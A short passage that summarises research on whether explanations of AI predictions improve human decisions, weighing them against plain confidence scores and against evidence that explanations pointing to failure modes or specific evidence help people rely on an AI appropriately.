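The evidence is mixed. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which explanations improved people's performance on average, though the effect seems to depend on the type of explanation, the task and the user's expertise. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which explanations of individual predictions did not significantly improve performance compared with simply showing the model's confidence. A confidence score is much easier to produce than a surrogate, so it is a demanding but fair baseline.

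*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites evidence that explanations showing where and why an AI might fail help people make better decisions about when to rely on it. It also cites evidence that people rely on an AI more critically when they have to engage with the explanation before deciding. In the paper's own experiment, where people answered questions together with an AI, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.
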